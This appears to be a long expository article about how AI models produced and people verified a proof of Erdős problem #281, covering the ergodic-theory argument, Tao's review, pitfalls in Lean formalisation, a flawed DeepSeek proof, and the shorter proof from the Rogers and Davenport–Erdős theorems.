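The old classes removed the small integers one at a time, because each class contained the next integer on the list. The smallest positive member of each new class is roughly a third or two thirds of the modulus. A class with a very large modulus therefore removes nothing until N is also very large, and by then it removes only a tiny share.

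None of this contradicts the theorem, because the moduli 4, 8, 16, … do not satisfy its hypothesis. The new remainders prove this, but a simpler proof is the all-zero choice, which leaves 3/4 of the integers uncovered, as it does for the powers of 4. No shift turns the original choice into the all-zero one, since x would need remainder 0 modulo 4 and 1 modulo 8, which is impossible. The averaging argument shows only that some choice leaves a set of upper density at least μ(C) uncovered, and another choice may leave more.

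### One k for every residue choice

So far the proof shows that each residue choice, taken alone, eventually leaves less than any given ε uncovered. But Erdős and Graham asked for a single k that works for all choices at once.

The functions xᵏ show how much the two statements can differ. For any x from 0 up to but not including 1, xᵏ goes to 0 as k grows. It falls below 0.1 at k = 22 if x is 0.9, at k = 230 if x is 0.99, and at k = 2,302 if x is 0.999. No single k brings xᵏ below 0.1 for every x, because the k required grows without limit as x approaches 1.

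Dini's theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen. If a sequence of continuous functions on a compact space decreases at every point to a continuous limit, then the convergence is uniform, meaning that for every ε > 0, the same k works at every point to bring the functions within ε of the limit. The theorem does not apply to the functions xᵏ because their domain lacks the endpoint 1 and so is not compact. Including that endpoint would make the limit discontinuous, since it would jump from 0 to 1 there.

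The residue choices for #281 satisfy all the conditions. Each choice is a point in a space, and the function at stage k gives the density of integers that the choice leaves uncovered after k classes. It never increases with k because adding a class cannot uncover any integers. It is continuous because it depends only on the first k remainders. The limit function is 0 everywhere by the previous argument. The space is compact because each modulus allows only finitely many remainders.

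The compactness argument also works without Dini's theorem. Suppose that for some ε > 0 and every k, at least one list of k remainders leaves a density of ε or more uncovered. There are only n₁ possible first remainders, so infinitely many of these lists begin with the same one. Among those lists, infinitely many also share a second remainder, and continuing in this way gives an infinite residue choice.

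For any k, the first k remainders of this choice also begin some longer list that leaves at least ε uncovered. These k remainders cover no more than the longer list does, so they leave at least ε uncovered too. This holds for every k, which contradicts the result that the uncovered share goes to 0 for every infinite choice. So D(k), the largest uncovered share after k moduli, must go to 0, which answers the question of Erdős and Graham.

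DeepSeek's proof begins correctly, with essentially this compactness argument. We could repair its faulty step with the averaging argument, since μ(C) would be at least ε and some shifted choice would leave an upper density of at least ε.

### Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality

Okonkwo reports that Terence Tao recognised the model's argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, a standard way of translating questions about the density of sets of integers into questions about a space with a measure and a map that preserves that measure. Here the space is the profinite integers and the map adds 1. The model's version relies more than usual on Birkhoff's theorem.

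Birkhoff's theorem concerns averages along the path a point x follows when the map is applied repeatedly. One such average is the share of the first N steps that land in a given set. For almost every x, meaning all x outside a set of measure 0, this share converges as N grows. If the map is ergodic, meaning that every set it leaves unchanged has measure 0 or 1, the limit is the measure of the given set.

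Adding 1 to a profinite integer is an ergodic map. Suppose this map leaves a measurable set E unchanged. For any modulus n, adding 1 moves the part of E in one residue class onto the part in the next, so E takes up the same share, μ(E), of every class. It therefore takes up that share of any finite union of classes. These unions can approximate E as closely as we like, so μ(E) = μ(E)², and μ(E) is 0 or 1.

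Birkhoff's theorem, applied to C, shows that for almost every shift x, the set of numbers n with x+n in C has density μ(C). The Fatou argument guarantees only that for at least one x, this set has upper density at least μ(C).

For every x and every k, the numbers n with x+n in C are among those with x+n in Cₖ, which have density μ(Cₖ). The limit superior of f_N(x) is therefore at most μ(C) for every x, and since its average is at least μ(C), it must equal μ(C) for almost every x. Birkhoff's theorem adds only that this upper density is an ordinary density, which #281 doesn't need. In the example, every ordinary integer x is an exception, because its share is 0, while the share for almost all shifts is about 0.503.

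Birkhoff's theorem is usually proved with a maximal inequality, which controls the averages for all N at once. Tao's lecture notes *254A Lecture 9 Ergodicity* (2008) derive the theorem this way, and *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems* calls the maximal theorem the key to proving it. For a set E and a threshold λ, a starting point x is bad if, for some N, more than a fraction λ of the points x+1, …, x+N lie in E. The inequality bounds the measure of the set of bad points by μ(E)/λ.

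This gives another way to find the shift. Assume again that μ(C) is positive, and let E be the set of profinite integers that survive the first k classes but not all the later ones. Its measure, μ(Cₖ) − μ(C), tends to 0 as k grows. Let λ = μ(C)/2, and choose k large enough that μ(E) < λ. The bad points then have measure less than 1, so some x is not bad.

For this x, the share of the points x+1, …, x+N that lie in Cₖ approaches μ(Cₖ) as N grows, and for every N at most a share λ of them lie in E. The share in C is therefore at least about μ(C)/2 for every large N. This is stronger in one respect than the Fatou argument, which gives a positive upper density and so only guarantees a large share for infinitely many N.

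According to Okonkwo, Tao checked the proof by reworking it in combinatorial language, using the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality in place of Birkhoff's theorem. The inequality is the corresponding result for averages over intervals.

Its simplest version uses dyadic blocks, the blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … consecutive integers made by repeatedly cutting a long range in half. If two of these blocks overlap, one contains the other. In course notes on the inequality, Tao uses this property to replace any finite collection of blocks with those not contained in any other, which do not overlap but still cover the same integers.

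Suppose that E contains 1 in every 1,000 integers of a long range, and consider all the blocks in which E takes up more than a tenth of the integers. The blocks that are not contained in a larger one of these do not overlap, so their total length is less than ten times the number of integers in E, or less than 1/100 of the range. All the other blocks lie inside them, so fewer than 1 in 100 integers lie in *any* block where E is this common, whatever the block's length. For intervals that can start anywhere, a similar argument gives the same kind of bound with a larger constant.

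### Why the proof gives no value of k

The theorem guarantees that a suitable k exists for every ε, but the proof gives no estimate of how large k is. The compactness argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that no k works, without calculating a value for k.

The limit argument for μ(Cₖ) has the same limitation. A bounded sequence that only moves in one direction must converge, a basic fact Tao discusses in *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007). For every ε there is an N after which the sequence stays within ε of its limit, but the fact alone gives no bound on N. A sequence could stay at 1 for a million terms and then drop to 0.

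No formula can give k from ε alone, because k also depends on the moduli. For the primes 2, 3, 5, …, six moduli bring the uncovered share below 0.2. The primes above 1,000 also satisfy the hypothesis of #281, but the first of them is 1,009, so each modulus covers at most 1/1,009 of what the others leave. Getting below 0.2 requires more than 1,600 of these moduli. Starting with larger primes makes the required number of moduli as large as we like.

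For a particular sequence that satisfies the hypothesis, a computer can still find k by calculating D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on until one of them falls below ε. The theorem guarantees that the search ends. Rogers' theorem makes each step much easier, because the computer needs to check only the all-zero choice instead of every combination of remainders.

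## Checking the proof by hand and in Lean

Neel Somani posted a link to the ChatGPT conversation in the Erdős Problems discussion thread for #281, with a short summary of the argument, and asked for verification. He said he thought the proof was most likely to fail at the step from a set of positive Haar measure to a shift that leaves a positive upper density of ordinary integers uncovered.

It was sensible to doubt this step because it takes the proof from the profinite integers back to the ordinary ones, and the hypothesis of #281 can't be applied without it. A reader who knows measure theory can also examine it without first working through the rest of the proof.

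### Tao's review

Terence Tao read the proof and found no errors. He wrote in the thread that the lack of errors impressed him more than the method did. He said the main danger in this problem was a mistake with "interchanges of limits or quantifiers", which earlier generations of language models would almost certainly have made.

In a proof of Problem #281, it is easy to make the mistake of taking the limits in N and k in whichever order is convenient, or of treating a separate k for each choice of residues as a single k that works for all of them.

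Someone who reads a proof line by line can accept the same shortcut its author took. Tao's combinatorial version of the proof, based on the maximal inequality, guards against this. It doesn't need profinite integers, and it shows exactly where the order of the limits matters.

Suppose some residue choice leaves shares d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ d₃ ≥ … of the integers uncovered, and these shares converge to d > 0. The aim is to find a residue choice that violates the hypothesis.

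1. Choose k so large that dₖ − d is less than d/2. For any later stage K, let E be the set of integers that survive the first k classes but not the first K. Its density is less than d/2.
2. Call an integer x bad if, for some N, more than a share d/2 of the integers x+1, …, x+N lie in E. Go through the integers from left to right. At each bad x, mark off such a stretch and continue from x+N. The stretches do not overlap, and if we move each one place to the left, they cover every bad integer. Since E takes up more than d/2 of each stretch, the bad integers have density at most the density of E divided by d/2, which is less than 1. So some integer x is not bad.
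3. Let L be the least common multiple of the first k moduli. The integers that survive k classes repeat with period L, so they make up at least 0.9d of any run of 10L or more consecutive integers. In a run that starts just after x, at most 0.5d of the integers lie in E. At least 0.4d therefore survive all K classes.
4. Subtract x from every remainder. The first K classes of the new choice leave at least 0.4d of the integers from 1 to N uncovered, for every N ≥ 10L.
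5. Such a choice exists for every K, so compactness gives one infinite choice with this property for every K at once. Only finitely many integers lie between 1 and N, so the survivors among them stop changing at some stage. The infinite list of classes therefore also leaves at least 0.4d of them uncovered, which contradicts the hypothesis.

The last step works because 10L depends only on k, which we fixed before considering any K. If the required N grew with K, there might be no N that worked for the infinite list. This happens when the i-th class is i mod 4ⁱ, because the first K classes then cover every integer from 1 to K. Here d₁ is 3/4 and d is at least 2/3, so k = 1 is enough and L is 4. For every K, some shift then leaves at least a quarter of the integers from 1 to N uncovered once N reaches 40.

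Reworking a proof with different tools is better evidence that it is correct than a second reading, because an error in the original would have to carry over into the new version to go unnoticed.

Tao also considered the problem "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", although translating it into ergodic theory would take some thought. In his view, Erdős and Graham surely knew of Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality but would not have tried them first. They may have thought the problem harder than it was because the standard methods for covering congruences seemed relevant but weren't. Tao thought that most of the people who looked at it later also had the wrong background, as experts in covering congruences and probabilistic combinatorics.

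This assessment came from someone who had already seen a solution, and most problems look easier then. The explanation about unfamiliar tools also weakened once a commenter found the two older theorems, because Erdős himself was an author of one of them.

### The objection about Fatou's lemma

Other people checked the proof with language models. According to Okonkwo, Gemini 3 Pro judged it correct. Another researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro on it repeatedly, and the model reported only one gap, in the second step, and suggested using Fatou's lemma to avoid it. Fatou's lemma serves the same purpose as the averaging argument, so this was apparently the same part Somani had singled out.

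Tao objected that the lemma gave an inequality in the wrong direction. He had just taught graduate measure theory and had seen the mistake many times. But the proposed fix applied the lemma to the complement of the set, which reverses the inequality, so the fix was correct.

The original proof used Birkhoff's theorem at this point and did not need the replacement, so this was less serious than the near miss Okonkwo considers it. It is still a reason to write out such steps in full, because "By Fatou's lemma" could refer to a valid argument or to a common error, and even an expert could not tell at first which one it was.

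### The Lean version

Aristotle and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap Google model, produced the formal proof of #281. The proof came with a request for an expert to look at it. The Erdős Problems site labels the problem "proved (Lean)".

Lean had accepted the proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that this doesn't show that the formal statement is the intended one. An expert therefore has to read the definitions, the hypothesis, the conclusion and the main theorem that connects them. The expert can leave the proof itself, usually by far the longest part, to the software.

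For #281, write U(a) for the integers that the residue choice a leaves uncovered, and Uₖ(a) for those left after k classes. For a given sequence of moduli, the theorem should have this form, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

- Hypothesis: ∀ a, U(a) has density 0.
- Conclusion: ∀ ε > 0, ∃ k, ∀ a, the density of Uₖ(a) is less than ε.

If the conclusion instead read "∀ ε > 0, ∀ a, ∃ k", k could depend on the choice of residues. The theorem would still be true, and its proof could leave out the compactness argument. Lean would accept a correct proof, but the theorem would not answer Erdős and Graham's question.

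A mistake in the hypothesis can be more serious. Suppose the hypothesis were that U(a) has density 0 for every residue choice *and every sequence of moduli*. The powers of 4 show that this is false. An implication with a false hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion, so proving the theorem would establish nothing about problem #281.

Lean protects against statements that are too strong to be true, but it can still accept a true statement that is weaker than the problem. If the hypothesis covered only the one residue choice in the conclusion, the powers of 4 would be a counterexample, and no proof could pass without a false axiom or a bug in the software.

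The definition of density also needs checking, because functions in Lean must return a value for every input, and a formal density function might return 0 for a set that has no density. The hypothesis would then allow uncovered sets without a density as well as sets of density 0. The theorem would still hold, because Birkhoff's theorem produces a residue choice whose uncovered set has an actual positive density. The argument from Fatou's lemma would no longer be enough, since it gives only a positive upper density.

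One way to test the definitions is to prove facts about known cases. A lemma proving that the primes satisfy the hypothesis would show that it can be satisfied. A second lemma, proving that the powers of 4 do not satisfy it, would help check that it is not too easy to satisfy.

A formal statement of another Erdős problem had caused trouble less than two months earlier. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) told other Lean users that Aristotle had proved problem #124 by itself, and asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was correct, because Google DeepMind's formal version seemed to have an issue.

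On #367, Boris Alexeev guarded against this by writing the final statement in the Lean version himself. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* describes how Wouter van Doorn proposed a disproof that depended on an identity, which Gemini Deep Think proved in about ten minutes. Tao spent half an hour turning that proof into a more elementary one by hand. Alexeev then used Aristotle to produce the rest of the Lean version.

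Kevin Barreto said in February 2026 that he had pushed for formal proofs in Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems, but that the idea was rejected because of the effort of checking that each statement was right. The study relied on human graders.

A formal proof also doesn't directly check the text that GPT-5.2 Pro wrote, because the person or AI system formalising the argument may fill a gap or take a different route without pointing it out. The Lean version is better evidence that the theorem is true, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but Tao's review is better evidence that the model's own argument was correct.

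### Axioms and other ways to mislead

Editors for Lean show a double blue tick beside a theorem once Lean accepts its proof. But the tick appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is missing. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean then treats the unproved claim as an axiom.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. A complete proof should use no more than Lean's three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). A missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

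Someone could add a false axiom by mistake. When formalising #281, they might assume Birkhoff's theorem to save the work of proving it, but forget to require that the map preserve the measure. The axiom would then be false, and Lean can derive any statement from a false axiom.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, also requires a complete project that records the exact versions of Lean and its mathematics library, so that other people can build it. A single Lean file is not enough, because Lean has a new release every month and the library changes daily. The author should also check that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors while leaving that file out.

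The checklist also warns that names and notation can mislead. Anyone can define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean also lets users redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, so a theorem can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else.

The manual's current advice puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file containing the statement without a proof. The tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written checkers, in case one has a bug. This would catch almost all the tricks above, but not a mistake in the trusted file.

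The documentation for a later formal proof is a useful example. A package on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, contains a disproof of one form of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The package description gives the theorem in ordinary notation and reports that it uses only the three standard axioms. It also notes that the theorem is weaker than another formal statement about the same conjecture, so readers don't have to compare the code to find out.

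### The DeepSeek proof that passed a check

sequin asked Claude Opus to compare DeepSeek's proof with GPT-5.2 Pro's, and Opus called them equivalent. It missed an error in one sentence of DeepSeek's proof, which exchanged the density with the infinite intersection. The comparison was unlikely to expose this error because both proofs reach the right answer and both use compactness to get from finite lists of remainders to an infinite one.

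One reader, CGamesPlay, replied that sequin could have rubber-stamped the proof personally just as rigorously. About two hours after the original post, Davidzheng quoted the faulty sentence, asked whether it was enough, and gave the counterexample with remainders modulo 6ⁿ. Paracompact confirmed it and added that if DeepSeek's claim were true, the whole problem would be a fairly trivial exercise.

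The readers' comments also contained small errors. Both said that no integers remain at the end, but −1 has remainder 6ⁿ − 1 at every step, so it is never removed. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because density counts only the positive integers, and none of those remain. Paracompact also gave the limit of the densities as about 0.56, by treating the steps as independent. The removed sets overlap more than they would if the steps were independent, and the limit is about 0.595. The counterexample still holds, since it needs only a limit above 0, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

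A reader could have noticed the problem more quickly by checking how DeepSeek's proof uses the hypothesis. The proof applies it only to the one residue choice it has constructed, and the powers of 4 show that density 0 for a single choice is not enough.

On #281, Gemini 3 Pro was right about a correct proof, but Opus misjudged a faulty one. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the most useful response because it identified a particular step that people could examine. Asking a model to find the first unjustified step is probably better than asking it to compare two proofs or say whether a proof is correct, although two or three cases are too few to establish this.

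### An order for the checks

For a similar result, it makes sense to start with the checks that cost least:

1. Find every place where the proof uses the hypothesis, and ask whether a weaker hypothesis would have been enough. If it would, and the weaker version has a known counterexample, the proof is wrong.
2. Test each general claim on small examples, including some that fail the hypothesis. For #281, the primes and the powers of 4 are good choices.
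3. Ask a model, in a new conversation, for the first step that lacks a justification. Look at the step it names and ignore any overall verdict.
4. Post the full proof where specialists will see it, say how you obtained it, and name the step you trust least. A reviewer who has doubts about that step can try to derive it with other tools.
5. Write the formal statement by hand before asking an AI system for a Lean proof, and have a second person compare it with the original wording of the problem.
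6. Build the complete project on another computer, list the axioms, and run comparator against the handwritten statement.

The first two checks need no specialist software, and either would have been enough to reject DeepSeek's proof. The fifth is easy to put off until a formal proof exists, but by then people are tempted to assume the statement means what they hope it means.

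## The shorter proof from results of 1936 and 1966

None of these checks shows whether a theorem is new. Soon after Somani posted the proof, forum user KoishiChan commented in the same thread that a 1966 textbook, *Sequences* by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, contains a theorem of C. A. Rogers about removing congruence classes from the integers. Rogers's theorem and a known result about the multiples of an infinite set of numbers together settle #281 almost immediately. Terence Tao traced the result about multiples to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős.

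Rogers' theorem identifies the choice of remainders that leaves the most integers uncovered. The Davenport–Erdős theorem then describes what that choice leaves uncovered when the list of moduli is infinite.

### Rogers' theorem

For any finite list of moduli, the uncovered set has its greatest density when every remainder is 0.

One class modulo 4 and one class modulo 6 together cover a set of integers that repeats every 12. If both remainders are 0, the classes cover 0, 4, 6 and 8 among the numbers from 0 to 11, which leaves 8/12 = 2/3 of the integers uncovered. If the remainders are 0 and 1, the classes cover 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8, which leaves 7/12 uncovered. The other 22 combinations also leave either 2/3 or 7/12 uncovered, because the two classes share either one of the 12 numbers or none.

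Any two moduli behave like this. Their classes share either nothing or one full class modulo the least common multiple, and they always share something if both contain 0. With three moduli the theorem is less obvious. Overlaps between pairs of classes reduce the total covered, but where all three classes overlap, adding up the pairwise overlaps overstates the reduction. Tao gives the example of 2, 3 and 6. The remainders 1, 1 and 2 leave only the multiples of 6 uncovered, which are 1/6 of the integers, while three zeros leave 1/3 uncovered.

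The all-zero choice can leave a very different share of the integers uncovered than a typical choice does. If we pick each remainder independently at random, any given integer avoids the class modulo n with probability 1 − 1/n. The average uncovered share is therefore the product of these probabilities, just as for coprime moduli. For 4 and 6 it is 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, which lies between 7/12 and 2/3.

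For longer lists the gap can be very large. Suppose the moduli are all the integers from N + 1 to M. The product is then N/M, which is close to 0 if M is much larger than N. But *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (Filaseta, Ford and colleagues, 2006) states that early work of Erdős implies that the all-zero choice can leave almost all integers uncovered when N is large and M is N raised to a power only slightly above 1. Testing random remainders for such a list would not show how bad the worst case is.

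### Setting the remainders to 0, one prime at a time

The proof changes the remainders to 0 in stages, one stage for each prime, and shows that the covered set never grows. Tao describes this as basically Rogers' argument in more modern language.

For the moduli 4 and 6, we can arrange the numbers from 0 to 11 by their remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3:

| | 0 (mod 4) | 1 (mod 4) | 2 (mod 4) | 3 (mod 4) |
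|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mod 3) | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 (mod 3) | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 (mod 3) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

The class 0 (mod 4) is the first column. The class 1 (mod 6) consists of 1 and 7, both in the middle row. Together the two classes cover five numbers, three in the middle row and one in each of the other rows.

We start with the prime 2. The class 1 (mod 6) contains the odd numbers that leave remainder 1 modulo 3. We replace "odd" with "even" and keep the condition modulo 3, which gives the class 4 (mod 6), or 4 and 10 in the table. The first column already covers 4, so the middle row has only two covered numbers, and the total number covered falls to four.

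The next prime is 3. The class 4 (mod 6) becomes 0 (mod 6), so both remainders are now 0. The new class consists of 0 and 6. The first column already covers 0, so the total stays at four.

The general argument works the same way. Let L be the least common multiple of the moduli, and let q be the highest power of a prime p that divides L. Arrange the numbers from 0 to L − 1 in a table with a column for each remainder modulo q and a row for each remainder modulo L/q. In any row, each class is either absent or fills the columns in one class modulo some power of p. If p does not divide the modulus, that power is 1 and the class fills the row. Together, the classes present in a row cover at least as much of it as the largest of them does.

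We now change the remainders modulo powers of p to 0 and leave everything else alone. Each row contains the same classes as before, with the same sizes, but they are now nested. If p is 2, for example, the multiples of 8 lie inside the multiples of 4, which lie inside the even numbers. So the classes together cover as much of the row as the largest one does, which is no more than they covered before. This holds in every row, so the total cannot rise. After we do this for each prime that divides L, every remainder is 0, which proves the theorem.

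The nesting is essential, as an example with pairs of integers (x, y) instead of single integers shows. The pairs with x even, those with y even, and those with x + y even play the role of classes with remainder 0. These three sets cover every pair, because if x and y are both odd, their sum is even. But if we replace "y even" with "y odd", the sets miss the pairs with x odd and y even, which are a quarter of all pairs, so the all-zero choice leaves less uncovered than this one.

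### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

When every remainder is 0, an integer is covered if at least one modulus divides it. Let Aₖ be the density of the integers that at least one of the first k moduli divides. These densities never fall as k grows and never exceed 1, so they have a limit A. The lower density of a set is the limit inferior, as N grows, of the share of the integers from 1 to N that belong to the set. In 1936, Davenport and Erdős proved in *On sequences of positive integers* that the integers divisible by at least one modulus in the infinite list have lower density A.

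This can fail badly for other remainders, as it does for the powers of 4 with the remainders 1, 2, 3, and so on. By the theorem, this cannot happen when all the remainders are 0.

The proof uses a different way of weighting the integers. Fix a number s > 1 and draw a positive integer at random, giving n a probability proportional to 1/nˢ. The chance of drawing a multiple of d is then exactly 1/dˢ. Let P(s) be the chance of drawing a multiple of at least one modulus. As s falls towards 1, the draw puts less and less of its weight on small numbers, and P(s) tends to A for two reasons:

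1. P(s) is at least the chance of drawing a multiple of one of the first k moduli, which tends to Aₖ as s tends to 1. Since this holds for every k, P(s) cannot settle below A.
2. P(s) is never above A. In a random draw, the number is divisible by pʲ with probability 1/pʲˢ, independently for different primes p. These probabilities rise as s falls, so for any finite set of moduli, the chance that one of them divides the number also rises. For the first k moduli it approaches Aₖ from below, so it is at most A for every s > 1.

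The multiples of the first k moduli have density Aₖ, so the lower density of the whole set is at least A. If it were larger, the share of multiples among the integers from 1 to N would stay above some number c > A for all large N. P(s) would then be above c, or close to it, when s was close to 1. This contradicts the limit of P(s), so the lower density is A.

The second reason depends on the remainders being 0. A multiple of a modulus is still a multiple after we multiply it by any integer, so larger powers of primes can only help. A number in a class such as 1 (mod 6) may leave that class when we multiply it.

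Davenport and Erdős also proved that the multiples have logarithmic density A. The logarithmic density is the limit, as x grows, of the sum of 1/n over the multiples n up to x, divided by log x. They used this result to show that every sequence of positive lower density contains an infinite chain in which each number divides the next. Problem #281 needs only their result about the lower density of the multiples.

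The theorem cannot give an ordinary density, because Abram Besicovitch had shown in 1934 that a set of multiples may not have one. The blocks of moduli described above provide an example. Take all the integers from N + 1 to 2N as moduli, with N so large that their multiples have very low density. Keep adding such blocks, each much further out than the last, so that the densities of their multiples add up to less than 1/10. After any finite number of blocks, less than a tenth of the integers are multiples. But every number in a block is a multiple of itself, so for infinitely many N, at least half of the integers from 1 to 2N are multiples.

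### The answer to #281

With both theorems, the proof takes three lines:

1. By the hypothesis, the all-zero choice leaves a set of density 0 uncovered, so the multiples of the moduli have density 1.
2. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the densities Aₖ therefore tend to 1, which means that the share 1 − Aₖ left by the all-zero choice after k moduli tends to 0.
3. By Rogers' theorem, no other choice leaves more than 1 − Aₖ after k moduli, so for any ε > 0 a single k works for every choice.

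If D(k) is the largest share of the integers that any choice of residue classes for the first k moduli leaves uncovered, Rogers' theorem gives D(k) = 1 − Aₖ. The argument then shows that D(k) tends to the upper density of the integers that no modulus divides. This holds for *every* sequence of moduli, which is more than Erdős and Graham asked.

The two theorems also give a second way to repair DeepSeek's proof. Rogers' theorem lets us replace the choice that the proof found by compactness with the all-zero choice. The Davenport–Erdős theorem then justifies the faulty step for the all-zero choice, if "density" means upper density.

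### How the two proofs compare

The older route uses the hypothesis only for the all-zero choice of residues. If that choice leaves density 0, then D(k) tends to 0, so every other choice also leaves density 0. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses the hypothesis for choices that it constructs by shifting the remainders and that can't be known in advance.

The two arguments are still closely related. For the all-zero choice, let C be the set of profinite integers that no modulus divides. The model's argument, with Birkhoff's theorem, shows that for almost every shift of C, the ordinary integers in the shifted set have density equal to the Haar measure of C. The Davenport–Erdős theorem shows that, without a shift, the ordinary integers in C have *upper* density equal to that measure.

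Rogers' theorem also makes it practical to test a given k. Suppose the moduli are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, and we want the uncovered share to be below 0.2 for every choice of remainders. With all remainders 0, the composite moduli cover nothing new, so only the primes matter. The share is 0.208 with the moduli up to 12 and 0.192 once 13 is included, so the smallest suitable k is 12. Checking this directly would mean examining 13!, or more than six billion, combinations of remainders.

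The model's proof needs neither older theorem, and it also works in some settings where Rogers' theorem fails. For pairs of integers, we can average over squares instead of intervals, and the rest of the argument carries over with little change. If every choice of shifted sets leaves an uncovered set of density 0, a single k still works for all of them. But checking the all-zero choice is no longer enough. The three parity conditions cover every pair when the remainders are all 0, but another choice leaves a quarter of the pairs uncovered. If we continue the list with sets so sparse that together they cover less than half of that quarter, more than 1/8 of the pairs stay uncovered for that choice, however large k is.

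Birkhoff's theorem gives another small advantage, even for ordinary integers. The model's proof still works if we assume only that every choice leaves a set of *lower* density 0, so that the uncovered share comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often but may rise in between. If C had positive measure, Birkhoff's theorem would give a choice whose uncovered set has positive ordinary density, contradicting this assumption. The older route does not work under the weaker assumption, because it relies on the all-zero choice alone. In Besicovitch's example, we can extend each block beyond 2N so that the share of multiples comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. The all-zero choice then leaves a set of lower density 0, although more than 9/10 of the integers remain uncovered at every finite stage.

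Tao called the model's argument elegant and wrote in the thread that it was rather different from the proof in the literature. The two proofs share no main step, and each proves something the other doesn't. The three-line proof is short mainly because it uses two theorems that other people had already proved. With the proofs of those theorems written out, it would probably be about as long as the model's.

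### Why nobody made the connection

Rogers never published his theorem himself. It appears on pages 242 to 244 of Halberstam and Roth's book, where a footnote describes it as "unpublished; communicated to the authors by Professor Rogers". Tao could find only three later works that cite it: a 1996 paper by Lewis, the paper by Filaseta and colleagues published in a journal in 2007, and a 2008 work by Ford that mentions it briefly.

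Filaseta and colleagues are the most telling example because they were studying almost the same objects. They proved conjectures of Erdős, Selfridge and Graham about how much of the integers a set of large moduli can cover. Their paper has a symbol for the largest density that a finite set of moduli can leave uncovered, which is what #281 asks about. Yet they thank the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum for telling them about Rogers' theorem.

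Tao suggests that the theorem was rarely cited, and unknown to AI tools, because it was not available online. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a freely available version of the 2006 paper states the theorem clearly, although without a proof. An equivalent result by R. J. Simpson had also been in print since 1986, as a lemma in a paper on exact coverings that Kucheriaviy cites. Someone looking for the worst choice of remainders could have found either. But Problem #281 reads like a question about covering congruences, and it becomes a question about multiples only once we know that the worst remainders are all 0. A search for earlier work on the problem as stated would probably not have turned up a 1936 paper about divisibility.

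It is harder to explain why Erdős missed it. He had proved half of the solution himself, and in the 1990s he was still recommending Halberstam and Roth's book as excellent. In that decade he also recalled the 1936 theorem while asking what happens when the excluded remainders are not all 0, a question he thought was difficult even with one remainder for each modulus.

Tao emailed Tenenbaum to ask about this. According to Okonkwo, Tenenbaum agreed that the two theorems settle the problem immediately. He speculated that the wording had been "altered in some way" from what Erdős meant to ask, but no other version is known. If he is right, both proofs are correct but answer an easier question than Erdős intended.

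Tao offered a simpler explanation in the thread, which was that Rogers' theorem had not become as widely known as it deserved. He hadn't heard of it himself until KoishiChan found it. Several leading experts had not known it in the 2000s, so Erdős might not have recalled it when he and Graham were preparing a long survey in 1980. Tao also pointed out that the book mainly uses the theorem to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős.

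The wording of #281 fits Tao's explanation fairly well. The hypothesis requires density 0 for every choice of remainders, but anyone who had both theorems in mind would have seen that the all-zero choice is enough. This suggests that Erdős and Graham did not have Rogers' theorem in mind, though the wording could also be left over from a different question. Without an earlier draft to support that, a lapse of memory seems more likely.

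### What mathematicians did with Rogers' theorem next

Tao moved #281 to a different part of his wiki. On 19 January 2026, two days after Somani shared the ChatGPT conversation, Tao published a blog post with a full proof of Rogers' theorem. He stated the theorem for finite cyclic groups, which are the remainders modulo a fixed number under addition. Readers pointed out in the comments that the theorem can fail for groups that aren't cyclic, and that four lines in a finite plane give a counterexample.

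In a paper from the spring of 2026, Kucheriaviy started from Tao's proof and studied which other number systems have the same property. In the integers, a class with remainder 0 consists of the multiples of some n. In a general commutative ring, a system with addition and multiplication, the corresponding sets are ideals. An ideal is a set closed under addition, subtraction, and multiplication by anything in the ring. The question is whether shifting some of the ideals in a finite collection can ever make them cover less.

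Kucheriaviy proves that the analogue of Rogers' theorem holds for an order, a type of ring of algebraic integers, exactly when the order is a Dedekind domain, meaning that every nonzero ideal factors uniquely into prime ideals. The Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers, have this property. In a Dedekind domain, powers of prime ideals play the same role as prime powers in the original proof, and the powers of any one prime ideal are nested.

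The smaller ring of numbers a + 2bi does not have this property. Kucheriaviy's counterexample consists of three ideals, which contain the numbers 2u + 2vi with v even, with u even, and with u + v even, respectively. These are the same three parity conditions that made the theorem fail for pairs of integers. Shifting the ideal with u even by 2 gives the numbers with u odd, which the other two ideals already cover. The numbers with u even and v odd are then no longer covered.

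The same conditions do not give a counterexample in the Gaussian integers, because the set with v even is not an ideal there. Multiplying by i swaps the roles of u and v.

Kucheriaviy also shows that, for a finite commutative ring, the theorem holds exactly when the ring splits into parts whose ideals are nested, so the nesting that Rogers' proof relies on is also necessary. The theorem never fails for two ideals, and if it fails for a ring, it fails for some set of three ideals in that ring.

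## Announcing the result and correcting its status

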